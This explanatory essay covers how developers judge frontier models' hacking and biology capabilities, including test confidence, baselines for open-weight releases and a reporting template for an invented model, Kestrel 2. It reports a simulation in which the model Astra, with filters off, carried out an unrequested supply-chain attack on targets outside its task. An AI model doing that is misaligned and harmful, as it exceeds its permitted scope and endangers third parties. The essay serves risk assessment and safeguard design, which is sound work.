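A developer that wants the chance below 1% before relaxing its safeguards would have to keep them after either result. If the model also failed a second, independent test, the chance would fall to 0.7%. But hacking tests tend to share weaknesses, such as undefended targets, so a second failure would probably lower it by less. If no practical test could change the decision, the time is better spent on safeguards.

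The published evidence on Astra is mixed. In Irregular's tests, it solved far more challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol but none in the highest difficulty category. On 28 September, the British AI Security Institute reported on a simulation it had run with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, reaching targets outside its task through software they depended on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

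The simulated attack was therefore a known behaviour that had become almost five times as common with Astra, which is still alarming. Under OpenAI's wording, a model can qualify as Critical by exploiting many hardened systems, even if earlier models could occasionally exploit one. The classification supports strict safeguards for Astra, but it doesn't show that Astra has a new capability.

Treating a model as Critical also denies access to general customers' security staff, who use the same skills as attackers to find flaws in their own systems. OpenAI's limited access for testers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI can relax the restrictions if it later finds that Astra was below the threshold, but it couldn't undo an attack.

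### Compare the model with what attackers already have

A developer that releases an open-weight model can't add restrictions later. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. OpenAI judged that even this version did not reach its High capability level in either field. It also compared this version with open models already available, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b without being fine-tuned itself. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

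Giving gpt-oss-120b more help than the models it was compared with was the cautious choice, because its advantage would probably have been smaller if testers had fine-tuned them all. The comparison is also the right one for judging a single release, since an attacker who already has an equally good model gains little from another.

But small steps can add up across developers, as they can across one developer's releases. Suppose ten developers in turn each release an open model that makes attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the best open model before it. Each developer can fairly call its own contribution marginal, but together the ten releases multiply the attackers' chance of success by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and none of the models can be withdrawn. An attacker could also combine several models, using the best one for each step.

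A fixed baseline avoids this. If the tenth developer's model were measured against a fixed year, it would show the whole 2.6-fold increase, even though other developers made nine of the ten releases. Anthropic measured the biological help that Mythos Preview gave against the tools of 2023, and its current threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021.

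That can seem unfair to the tenth developer, who would reduce the danger only slightly by holding back. Reporting both comparisons makes sense because the fixed baseline shows how much danger has built up. That matters more to a government deciding whether to protect laboratories or require screening of DNA orders.

### A template for reporting the finding

A short, standard record would let later testers see the basis for a verdict. The example below is for Kestrel 2, an invented model, and continues the firmware example. The attacker is the same, with $1,000 to spend at $5 an attempt.

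| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Kestrel 2 solved 14 of 20 exercises in attacking device firmware, with one attempt at each |
| Comparison set | Kestrel 1, from the same developer, and the strongest open-weight model on 1 November 2026 |
| Help given to the older models | Kestrel 2's scaffold, tools and length limits, with learned refusals removed. Up to 5,700 attempts for each model |
| Results of the retest | Kestrel 1 failed all 5,700 attempts. The open model succeeded twice in 3,800, on different exercises, and testing stopped there |
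| 95% interval for the success rate | Kestrel 2: 46% to 88%. Kestrel 1: below about 0.05% on average. Open model: 0.006% to 0.15% |
| Alternative explanations | Leaked answers are unlikely, because Kestrel 2 solved 7 of 10 exercises written after its training ended. An expert read all 14 solutions and found no cheating. Nobody has yet tried fine-tuning Kestrel 1 |
| Verdict on novelty | New relative to Kestrel 1 and this budget. Known, but very rare, relative to open models |
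| Verdict on danger | The cost of each solved exercise falls from about $9,500 with the open model to about $7. Treat as above the developer's hacking threshold |
| Decision | Allow firmware work only for vetted customers. Retest the hacking filter on firmware requests before release |
| Expiry date | 1 May 2027, or sooner if the price per attempt halves, a better scaffold appears or customers can fine-tune the model |

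The verdict on novelty could easily change. Without the open model's two successes, the testers would have called the capability new relative to the whole comparison set, and if fine-tuning brings it out in Kestrel 1, it will count as known there too. The verdict on danger is much less likely to change, because even at the least favourable ends of both intervals, Kestrel 2's cost per solved exercise is about one three-hundredth of the open model's. The developer can therefore restrict access now and settle the question of novelty later.
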